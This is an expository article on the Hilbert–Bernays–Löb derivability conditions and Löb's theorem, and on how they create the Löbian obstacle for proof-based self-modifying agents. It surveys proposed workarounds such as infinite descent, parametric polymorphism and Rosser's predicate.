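# The Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions and attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle

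## The derivability conditions, Löb's theorem and the obstacle for self-modifying agents

The Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions are three properties of an arithmetic formula that expresses that a given sentence has a proof. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays worked out a first version in 1939, and Martin Löb gave them their present form in 1955. Löb's theorem, which follows from them, limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

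In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to artificial agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered an agent that acts only on mathematical proof and can build a successor, which may be a rewritten version of itself. If the successor reasons in the same formal theory, the parent cannot prove in general that the successor's proofs lead to good actions, so it cannot approve the successor. They called this the Löbian obstacle. Later proposals change either the theory that the agent trusts or the provability predicate.

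### Provability inside arithmetic

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms that a computer can recognise, and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. Its language describes only natural numbers, so it seems to have no way to mention sentences or proofs.

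In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to express statements about proofs in arithmetic, by coding symbols, strings and proofs as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, and each string of symbols gets a single number from which the string can be recovered. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, then the sentence 0 = 0 can be coded as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, where the exponents are the numbers of the symbols in order. Proofs are finite lists of strings and can be coded in the same way. A mechanical computation can then check whether the number p codes a proof of the sentence with number n, and PA can express every such computation.

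There is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(p, n), that holds exactly when p codes a proof of the sentence with code n. The provability predicate is "there is a p such that Prf(p, n)". For a sentence φ, □φ states that φ has a proof, and a subscript on the □ names the theory in which the proof is made. Despite the notation, □φ contains the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

### The three conditions

For a theory T and its own provability predicate, the conditions are:

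- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence has a proof.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ). T proves that if an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does the conclusion.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has one too.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on logic and computability, explains why PA meets all three conditions. For D1, if φ has a proof, that proof has a definite code number, and PA can carry out the computation that checks it. For D2, joining a proof of φ→ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. PA can describe this operation on code numbers and prove that it works. D3 takes about a dozen pages to prove because the argument for D1 must be carried out inside PA.

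D1 is a rule about what T proves. It does not give the implication φ → □φ, which fails for any true sentence that T cannot prove. The converse, □φ → φ, is the implication that matters for agents. The soundness schema consists of all statements of this form, one for each φ. A theory is sound if it proves only statements true of the ordinary natural numbers. For a sound theory, every instance of the schema is true, but this does not guarantee that the theory can prove every instance.

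The conditions did not start out in this form. Gödel had only sketched a proof of his second incompleteness theorem, the result that a strong enough consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. Hilbert and Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, and for that they had to spell out what they needed from the provability predicate. Kurahashi (2020), in *A note on derivability conditions*, restates their requirements in modern notation:

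- If T ⊢ φ→ψ, then T ⊢ □φ→□ψ.
- If a formula ¬φ(x) with a free variable has a proof, then so does its instance for each number. T must prove this.
- If f(x) = 0 holds for some number x, then that fact has a proof. T must prove this too, for every primitive recursive f (roughly, every function that a program can compute using only loops of fixed length).

Löb started from a different question, which Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, about whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable or independent of the theory. Georg Kreisel replied the next year that the answer depends on which formula is chosen to express provability. Visser (2026) retells this history in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) looked for properties of the provability predicate that would force one answer. He listed four that Hilbert and Bernays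 had already established, including D1 and D2, and derived D3 from the other two. His proof of the theorem then needs only D1, D2 and D3, with D3, a single statement about the provability of provability, replacing the clauses about free variables and computable functions.

Kurahashi shows that a predicate can satisfy the 1939 conditions without satisfying Löb's, and vice versa, and that the two sets rule out proofs of different consistency statements. The 1939 conditions stop T from proving "no formula is provable together with its negation", while Löb's stop T from proving ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The first statement implies the second, so a theory that cannot prove the second cannot prove the first either. Löb's conditions therefore give the stronger unprovability result.

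The three conditions also do not determine what provability means. Visser points out that the formula x = x satisfies them, though it has nothing to do with proof. Any consequence of D1–D3 therefore holds for every predicate that satisfies these conditions, and an agent designer gains nothing by calling the predicate "verified" or "trusted" if it still satisfies all three.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

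Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. So T proves an instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema only when it already proves φ.

The proof adapts a paradox that Löb noted at the end of the 1955 paper. For any claim A, let B be the sentence "If B is true, then A is true." Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then A is true, which is exactly what B states. So B is true, and hence A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every claim is true. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic expresses truth for all sentences of arithmetic. But there is a formula for provability, and replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument into a valid proof, provided that □φ → φ is available at one step.

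The self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any property that a theory of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Applying the lemma to the property "if this sentence has a proof, then φ" gives a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). We now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). Diagonal lemma.
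2. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). One direction of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)). From line 2 by **D1**.
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ). From line 3 by **D2**.
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ). From line 4 by **D2** again.
6. T ⊢ □L → □□L. This is **D3**.
7. T ⊢ □L → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. T ⊢ □φ → φ. The assumption.
9. T ⊢ □L → φ. From lines 7 and 8.
10. T ⊢ L. From line 9 and the other direction of line 1.
11. T ⊢ □L. From line 10 by **D1**.
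12. T ⊢ φ. From lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ. The assumption enters only at line 8, and the conclusion follows four lines later, at line 12. To prevent a theory from proving line 12, one must either reject the assumption at line 8 or make one of the lines that depend on D1, D2 or D3 fail.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. His sentence H satisfies T ⊢ H ↔ □H, so T ⊢ □H → H, and the theorem gives T ⊢ H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states that PA can prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. An agent that reasons in PA can thus prove that Löb's theorem applies to its own theory.

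Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case. When φ is ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proved this sentence, Löb's theorem would give T ⊢ ⊥, and T would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory that satisfies D1–D3 does not prove its own consistency. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the theorem this way, taking 0 = S0 ("zero equals one") as the contradiction.

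The same result shows why consistency is not enough for an agent. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces a consistent theory. This theory proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. An agent that acted on everything the theory proves would act on false beliefs without ever running into a contradiction.

### A parent agent and its successor

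Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a simple model of self-modification in which a parent, A1, can build a successor, A0, in a world with known deterministic laws. Both agents have the same goal, G. A0 performs an act only when it has found a proof that the act achieves G. Otherwise it does nothing, which leaves the world in a harmless default state. Similarly, A1 builds A0 only when it has found a proof that the result will be either G or the default state.

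Suppose a world has two registers, and the goal is for them to hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. A1 can write 2 and 6 itself without difficulty, because T proves that doing so achieves the goal, and A1 acts on that proof. A1 can use T without first proving that T is sound. The question of soundness arises only when A1 reasons about another agent's proofs.

Suppose then that A1 wants to leave the choice of numbers to A0, which reasons in the same theory T. Let b stand for the sentence "A0 performs act b". By inspecting A0's program, A1 can establish that A0 never acts without a proof:

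for every act b, b → □(b → G).

What A1 needs before it may build A0 is a statement about the registers themselves:

for every act b, b → G.

To get from the first line to the second, A1 has to remove the box. It knows that A0 performs b only if T proves "b → G", and it needs to conclude that "b → G" is true. This step requires the instance □(b → G) → (b → G) of the soundness schema for A0's theory, and A1 needs one such instance for every act A0 might perform.

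A1 also reasons in T, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the instance for a given b only if it can already prove b → G for that b. A1 can do this for the act of writing 2 and 6, but then it has found the solution and has no use for A0. Restricting the instances to statements about acts and goals does not help, because the theorem applies to each sentence separately.

Consider a bad act, such as writing 3 and 5, which gives the right sum but the product 15. T proves that writing 3 and 5 fails to achieve G. If T also proved that writing them achieves G, it would follow in T that A0 never writes them. A0 might then find that spurious proof and write them, and T, which can verify any finite computation, would prove that A0 did. T would then be inconsistent. So A0 will write 3 and 5 only if T is inconsistent. A1 can prove this, but it cannot prove that T is consistent. Even in a world of two registers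 and simple arithmetic, A1 therefore cannot rule out a mistake that we know will not happen, unless it works out by other means what A0 will do.

### Ever weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor. Start with a theory T₀, such as PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. If PA is sound, so are all of these theories. Löb's theorem does not prevent T₁ from proving that T₀ is sound, because the box now refers to provability in T₀ rather than in T₁. An agent that reasons in T₁ can therefore infer φ from "T₀ proves φ", and can approve a successor that uses T₀.

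But that successor has a weaker theory than its parent. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can build one with T₉, which can build one with T₈, and after ten steps the line reaches T₀, with no weaker theory left in the sequence. Starting higher only postpones this. One can combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single theory T_ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal (ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers). An agent using T_ω can approve a successor with Tₙ for any finite n, but it has to choose one, and then only n steps remain. Higher ordinals do not change the outcome, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

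The agent can also prove less after each rewrite, so it is hardly improving. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not. A less self-referential example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. For any particular height of hydra, PA proves that every strategy eventually wins, but it does not prove this for all heights at once. A theory that adds the soundness schema for PA, in the form that allows a number variable inside φ, does prove it. PA proves that the statement for each height has a proof in PA, and the schema turns this into the statement for all heights.

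### Three principles that collide

Löb's theorem alone does not prevent an agent from building another agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the difficulty to three design requirements, each of which seems reasonable by itself.

The Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should not have to foresee its successor's exact acts. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program would already play as well as the program. In the model, A1 may therefore reason about "whatever act A0 performs" but may not compute that act in advance. Without this principle, A1 could run through A0's whole search, see that it ends with 2 and 6, and prove the result directly.

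Under the tiling principle, an agent's standard for acting should approve successors with the same standard, and these should approve theirs, without end, like identical tiles covering a floor. The chain of ever weaker theories works except that it doesn't satisfy this principle.

Finally, the naturalistic principle treats building an agent as an ordinary action, subject to the same test as writing a number into a register. A designer who dropped this principle could exempt successors from the test, for example with a rule that approves any agent whose program is a copy of the parent's. Such a rule would permit the copy without giving the parent any proof that the copy serves the goal, and it would not cover a successor with even a small improvement on its parent.

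### What the obstacle was meant to prove

In his announcement of the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argues for requiring proof because the risk of catastrophe accumulates over repeated self-modifications. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, an agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites. A proof from true axioms has no such failure rate per step, and a computer chip is deterministic enough for proofs about programs to be useful.

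Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the Löbian obstacle will prevent people from building AI. The announcement says the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". Yudkowsky defends the exercise by analogy with chess. He argues that describing a player with unlimited computing power is a long way from building a chess computer, but that someone who cannot even describe such a player is confused about the game. The announcement acknowledges that nobody can be certain the analogy holds for self-modifying AI.

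One commenter under the announcement objected that a self-improving AI might just as well resemble a growing economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that a result about one model out of perhaps billions is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that research has to begin with some formal model, and that a precise one at least allows people to say which properties it lacks. This seems right as a defence of studying the model, but it leaves open whether the model is relevant. The difficulty is real within the proof-based model. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still names Löb's theorem as the source of the "serious obstacles" that work on tiling for logical agents ran into.

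## Keeping the conditions and changing what the agent trusts

One family of proposals leaves D1–D3 alone. Every theory in it extends PA and has axioms that a computer can recognise, so the theory's own provability predicate satisfies all three conditions. Löb's theorem therefore still applies, and none of these theories can prove its own soundness schema. What changes is the theory the parent trusts, the statement it trusts that theory about, or the rule under which it builds successors. (One theory trusts another here when it proves the other's soundness schema.)

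### Infinite descent

The chain of ever weaker theories runs out when it reaches the weakest one. Herreshoff's proposal, infinite descent, avoids this by using an infinite sequence of theories, T–0, T–1, T–2, …, each consisting of PA and the soundness schema for the next. An agent that uses T–0 can build one that uses T–1, which can build one that uses T–2, and so on indefinitely.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no starting point. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents the proof, which is due to Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. However, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "every T–n proves a contradiction", and suppose that PA proves C. Each T–n contains PA, so it proves that T–(n+1) proves a contradiction. Since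 T–n also trusts T–(n+1), it proves the contradiction itself. So if PA proves C, then C is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA ⊢ □C → C, and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ C.

The collapse is an instance of a general theorem, which *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. A computer cannot list a sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves, in a single statement about all n, that the nth theory proves the next one consistent. Each theory can still prove the next one consistent as long as PA cannot prove that they all do.

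Herreshoff achieves this with a condition about ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, which are far stronger than PA. Write □ₙ for provability in T–n. For each formula φ, T–n now has the axiom:

if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, □ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x).

For any particular n, PA can check by computation whether n codes such a proof. If ZF is consistent, the answer is always no, so each T–n trusts T–(n+1). To prove that they all do, PA would have to prove that ZF is consistent, which it cannot.

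The proof that the repaired theories are consistent begins inside ZF. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The condition in T–n's extra axioms is then false, so they add nothing to PA. The theories from T–n up to T–0 form a finite chain like the one that starts from PA, and ZF proves that every theory in such a chain is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

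If T–0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent. Hence T–0 is consistent if ZF is. The same holds for the theories further down, because T–0 proves that T–1 is consistent, so if T–1 were inconsistent, T–0 would be too.

Albert Visser found a sequence of this kind in 1988, and Łełyk and Walsh rebuild it with nearly the same condition on ZF. They also note that its theories prove false statements. The collapse argument shows this for T–0 if we replace the contradiction with "ZF is inconsistent". Suppose PA proves that every T–n proves that ZF is inconsistent. Then T–n proves that T–(n+1) proves it, and T–n can reason by cases. If n does not code a contradiction in ZF, T–n's axiom applies and ZF is inconsistent. If n does code one, ZF is inconsistent anyway. So T–n proves that ZF is inconsistent.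 By Löb's theorem, PA proves without the supposition that every T–n proves this, so T–0 does too.

The harm this does depends on the goal. A consistent extension of PA never proves a false statement of the form "for all n, a checkable property holds", because PA could prove any counterexample, which would make the extension inconsistent. So in a computable world T–0 is reliable about "the reactor never overheats", but it can be wrong about whether something will eventually happen. For example, an agent using T–0 would accept a reward payable when a computer search finds a contradiction in ZF.

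### From every instance to the general statement

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that infinite descent lets an agent pass from "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" to "for every n, φ(n)". This step would be useful to an agent that will make many decisions, since it may be able to show that each decision will have a proof without having one proof that covers them all.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows that no consistent theory that contains PA and has computer-recognisable axioms can always go from proving "for every g, A(g) has a proof in this theory" to proving "for every g, A(g)". Let S be such a theory, and let A(g) be "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that, for every g, A(g) has a proof in S. If g is not such a code, a finite computation shows this and supplies the proof. If g is such a code, S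 is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). So if S could always take this step, it would prove "for every g, A(g)", which says that S is consistent.

T–0 is a theory of this kind, so the step sometimes fails when "I can prove" means provability in T–0. It succeeds when the proofs are in T–1, because T–0 has a soundness schema for T–1 that contains a variable. Weaver's counterexample does not work for T–1, since a contradiction in T–0 would not make T–1 prove everything. Infinite descent therefore gives a parent the general step for its successor's proofs, which it needs to build the successor, but not for its own proofs.

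### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's construction in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, keeps a single theory for parent and successor. It adds a constant κ to the language of PA, which stands for an unspecified natural number. The theory T_κ consists of PA and, for each sentence φ, which may mention κ, the axiom

κ > 0 → (□_κ φ → φ[κ–1]).

Here □_κ is provability in T_κ, and φ[κ–1] is φ with κ–1 in place of κ. If φ is the contradiction ⊥, there is no κ to replace, and the axiom becomes κ > 0 → ¬□_κ⊥. T_κ proves that if κ is greater than zero, then T_κ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove that κ is greater than zero.

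Without the shift from κ to κ–1, the schema would be useless. With φ as "κ = 0", the unshifted axiom would be that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves κ = 0, then κ = 0. If κ is not greater than zero, it is zero, so T_κ would prove □_κ(κ = 0) → κ = 0 in either case. Löb's theorem would then give T_κ ⊢ κ = 0, and the trust axioms, which require κ > 0, could never apply. The shifted axiom yields only κ–1 = 0, or κ = 1, so it does not supply the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

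T_κ is sound in a strong sense: its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number.

- If κ is 0, every trust axiom is true because its condition κ > 0 fails. The other axioms are those of PA, so all theorems are true.
- Suppose all theorems are true when κ is k, and now let κ be k+1. A trust axiom then states that if T_κ proves φ, φ is true with k in place of κ. That is the assumption of the induction, so the axioms are true, and so is everything that follows from them.

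To use T_κ, the agent needs a goal that it can divide into time steps, such as "the world stays safe for κ steps". Suppose A1 is considering a successor A0 that will act one step later, and will act only if it finds a proof in T_κ that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from then on. If κ is 0, A1 has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the trust axiom lets A1 conclude from A0's proof that A0's action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps. A1 checks the present step directly, which brings the total to κ. A1 can therefore approve A0, and A0 can approve its own successor by the same reasoning, and so on indefinitely with no loss of logical strength.

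A designer who accepts the soundness proof can conclude that the world stays safe forever, since κ could be any number, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion inside T_κ. "Safe for κ steps" is also an odd thing to believe, because a parent that counts κ steps ahead relies on its successor for only the remaining κ−1, while the successor again plans for κ. The agent reasons as though nothing after step κ mattered, and the horizon moves forward each time it builds a successor. The construction works mathematically, but it is hard to say what a rational agent would mean by κ.

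Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later brought a related idea, model polymorphism, to HOL, a family of theorem provers for higher-order logic. Their 2015 paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* lets the prover pass from "φ is provable" to φ, but requires assuming very large infinite sets. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers this paper. The larger plan was to prove a checked theorem about agents in a toy environment called Botworld, where an agent must prove an act safe for an arbitrary number of steps that the proof system does not specify. Kumar told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned what the theorem and a prototype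 agent would require.

### A sequence of sound theories

Infinite descent produces false theorems because its axioms claim too much. T–0 asserts that T–1 is sound, but T–1 proves that ZF is inconsistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the device and weakens the claim. Call these theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Sₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

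if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The consistency proof for T–0 carries over with small changes. Once we know that every Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of Sₙ is true, so Sₙ is sound. Fallenstein adds that S₀ can replace ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) in the definition. The proof then needs only the consistency of PA, of PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on.

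A consistency statement is enough for some trust. Let φ be a statement of the form "every number has property P", where P is checkable. If φ is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so Sₙ₊₁ refutes φ. If Sₙ₊₁ also proved φ, it would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Sₙ, which proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. Sₙ therefore proves □φ → φ for every φ of this form, where □ means provability in Sₙ₊₁.

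This covers goals that amount to avoiding something at every moment. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a finite computation can settle whether the world still exists at time t. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, extend this to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. If the rewards are computable and lie between 0 and 1, "this act does at least as well as the default" is equivalent to a statement about all pairs of cut-off times. For each pair, the act's rewards up to the first cut-off, plus the most that the remaining time could yield, must be at least the default's rewards up to the second. Each of these comparisons can be checked.

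Each successor still loses something, since Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and Sₙ₊₁ does not. But by one standard measure, the theories eventually stop getting weaker. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and these ordinals never increase along the sequence. Since ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, the theories from some point on have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all share PA's.

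Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that the theories cannot all be sound and also trust each other completely if a computer can list the sequence. Such theories cannot all be correct about statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, a checkable property holds" while each proves that the next one is. Trust one level lower is possible. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives Pakhomov and Walsh's result that there is a computable sequence of theories that are correct about statements of the form "some n has a checkable property", each of which proves this of the next. Fallenstein's restriction could therefore be relaxed somewhat, but not removed entirely.

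### A separate rule for building successors

All three constructions respect the naturalistic principle. A designer who gives it up can split the criterion in two:

- To perform an ordinary act b, the agent needs a proof in T of b → G.
- To build a successor, it needs only a proof in T that the successor will follow these same two rules.

A1 may now stop at b → □(b → G) without removing the box. It can inspect the program of a copy of itself and prove that the copy follows both rules, so the split criterion tiles with a single theory. If T is sound, every ordinary act by any descendant that meets the first rule will satisfy b → G.

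The designer can see this, but A1 cannot prove that building A0 serves the goal. The criterion must also distinguish building a successor from other actions, and it is unclear whether leaving a program running on someone else's computer counts as building one. Weaver describes a related gap. Suppose an agent accepts "A is provable" as permission for whatever A itself would permit, so that it can act when an assistant reports having proved A. If the agent can prove only "A is true or A is provable", it can prove neither half and cannot act, although A is true in both cases. Similarly, a plan that mixes direct action with delegation can fail to satisfy either rule.

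A sceptic about the whole problem might propose simply requiring a safety proof with every change and discarding any change that lacks one. Engineers already verify complicated programs. No method works for every possible program, but this matters little to an agent that can choose successors that are easy to verify.

But the agent in the model already follows this rule, and the difficulty is in finding the proof. When an agent replaces one sorting routine with a faster one, ordinary verification can show that the two always give the same output, without raising any question of soundness. The obstacle returns when a successor will act on proofs its parent has never seen. A designer who calls the first agent safe because it accepts only proved changes is assuming that whatever the agent proves is true, and the agent cannot prove the same about a successor that shares its theory. The sceptic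 is right about many individual modifications, but the reply is strongest for a long line of successors, where nobody can inspect the millionth design in advance and trust has to depend on how each agent chooses the next.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares also describe the procrastination paradox, which shows what goes wrong when an agent trusts its later self too easily. The agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it with the same choice and the same program at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button is never pressed.

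The argument relies on inferring "the button will be pressed" from "my later self will have a proof". In ZFC, Löb's theorem blocks that inference when the later self also uses ZFC. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

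Infinite descent brings the problem back. An agent could adopt the policy of waiting until a step whose number codes a contradiction in ZF, then pressing the button. T–0 proves that such a number exists, and so that the agent will press the button. But if ZF is consistent, no such number exists and the agent waits forever.

This cannot happen to an agent that waits only on a proof from a sound theory. If it waited forever, "the button will be pressed" would be false, and a sound theory would never have proved it. Parametric polymorphism and Fallenstein's sequence both avoid the problem for this reason. T_κ's trust depends on κ > 0, which T_κ cannot prove, and Sₙ's trust does not cover statements that something will eventually happen. Agents using these theories press the button, but they cannot use this trust to leave the task to a successor unless it has a deadline. "Pressed within a hundred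 steps" is checkable, so an agent using Sₙ can trust Sₙ₊₁ about it. The split criterion gives no such protection, because a copy that follows both rules always meets it, whether or not any copy ever presses the button.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that the paradox shows a problem, since it needs an endless line of successors. The button does get pressed in a finite universe, or if a deadline is built in from the start. That is correct, but it does not help infinite descent, which was designed to provide an endless line of successors.

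The obstacle also affects an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine cannot approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory, because it cannot prove that theory consistent. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could verify any action and might happen to verify the best one, and the machine cannot rule this out.

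## Weakening the conditions or replacing the provability predicate

The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2 and D3, but giving up D2 or D3 does not rescue the full soundness schema, because D1 alone rules it out. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence N that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability. Suppose T also proves the instance of the schema for N.

1. T ⊢ □N → N. The assumption.
2. T ⊢ N → ¬□N. Diagonal lemma.
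3. T ⊢ ¬□N. From lines 1 and 2, since □N would imply its own negation.
4. T ⊢ N. From line 3 and the diagonal lemma.
5. T ⊢ □N. From line 4 by **D1**.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so dropping D2 or D3 can rescue some instances of the schema but never all of them. Philosophers call this contradiction Montague's paradox, after the logician Richard Montague. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, blames the paradox for the lack of interest in treating notions such as necessity as predicates of sentences.

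The agent model produces sentences like N without any special construction. Suppose A0 has only one act, b, which it performs exactly when "b → G" has a proof, and suppose the act is bad, so T ⊢ b → ¬G. Then "b → G" is false if A0 performs b and true if it does not. So "b → G" holds exactly when it has no proof, and T can prove this from A0's program. This makes "b → G" a sentence like N, and T cannot prove the instance that A1 needs to rule out the bad act.

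Giving up D1 instead amounts to trusting a weaker theory. Kurahashi gives the example of Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA without induction. PA proves that this fragment is consistent, and provability in the fragment satisfies D2 and D3. D1 fails because PA proves sentences that the fragment does not. A designer who gives up D1 therefore faces the same chain of ever weaker theories as before.

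### Rosser's predicate

J. Barkley Rosser's provability predicate, □ᴿφ, means that φ has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code number. If T is consistent, no provable sentence has a refutation, so □ᴿ holds of exactly the same sentences as □. D1 still holds because T can check that none of the finitely many numbers smaller than the code of φ's proof codes a proof of ¬φ.

With Rosser's provability predicate, T can prove its own consistency in the sense that no formula is Rosser-provable together with its negation. If φ and ¬φ both have proofs, only the one with the smaller code counts (treating ¬¬φ as φ), and this argument can be formalized in T. But the argument also works for an inconsistent theory, so proving this doesn't show that T's proofs are reliable. An agent that acted on Rosser proofs in an inconsistent theory would follow whichever proof has the smaller code.

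Since T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, Löb's theorem implies that D2 and D3 cannot both hold. Which one fails depends on how the proofs are numbered. According to Kurahashi, Toshiyasu Arai constructed one Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 and another that satisfies D3. Without D2, A1 can't infer in general that A0 can combine two results into a third. Without D3, it can't infer that A0 can prove its own results are provable.

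Andrzej Mostowski's cruder predicate counts every proof except proofs of ⊥, so T proves ¬□⊥ immediately. It satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2, because it counts proofs of φ and of φ → ⊥ but not the resulting proof of ⊥. T still cannot prove that no formula is provable together with its negation.

Kurahashi also considers a third consistency statement, "some formula is unprovable", which is weaker than ¬□⊥ and which Gödel used in 1931. The three statements are equivalent for ordinary provability, but not always for other predicates. The predicates in the table have the usual form, "there is a number with a checkable property".

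| Conditions the predicate satisfies | What T cannot prove | What T can prove for some such predicates |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2, or D1 and D3 | | No formula is provable together with its negation |
| D1, D3, and the rule that T ⊢ φ→ψ gives T ⊢ □φ→□ψ | No formula is provable together with its negation | ¬□⊥ |
| D1, D2 and D3 | ¬□⊥ | Some formula is unprovable |
| D1, D2 as a single statement about all formulas, and a proof in T that every theorem of pure logic is provable | Some formula is unprovable | |

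However, A1 needs □ᴿ(b → G) → (b → G) for each act b, not a consistency statement. For some φ, T does prove □ᴿφ → φ even though Löb's theorem rules out a proof of □φ → φ. If T refutes φ, T also proves that no proof of φ comes before the refutation. Rosser's predicate ignores later proofs, so T proves ¬□ᴿφ and therefore □ᴿφ → φ.

To use this for "b → G", A1 would have to refute that sentence, that is, prove that A0 performs b and that G fails. In the two-register example, T proves only that *if* A0 writes 3 and 5, then G fails. This does not refute "b → G", which is true if A0 never writes them. Even where a refutation exists, A1 has to find it for each act separately, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. For an agent with a single bad act, the argument from D1 shows that the instance cannot be proved for Rosser's predicate either.

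### Payor's lemma

One useful result does survive without D3. It is due to James Payor and states that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gives a proof that starts from the tautology x → (□x → x):

1. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). From the tautology by **D1** and **D2**.
2. T ⊢ □x → x. From line 1 and the assumption.
3. T ⊢ □(□x → x). From line 2 by **D1**.
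4. T ⊢ x. From line 3 and the assumption.

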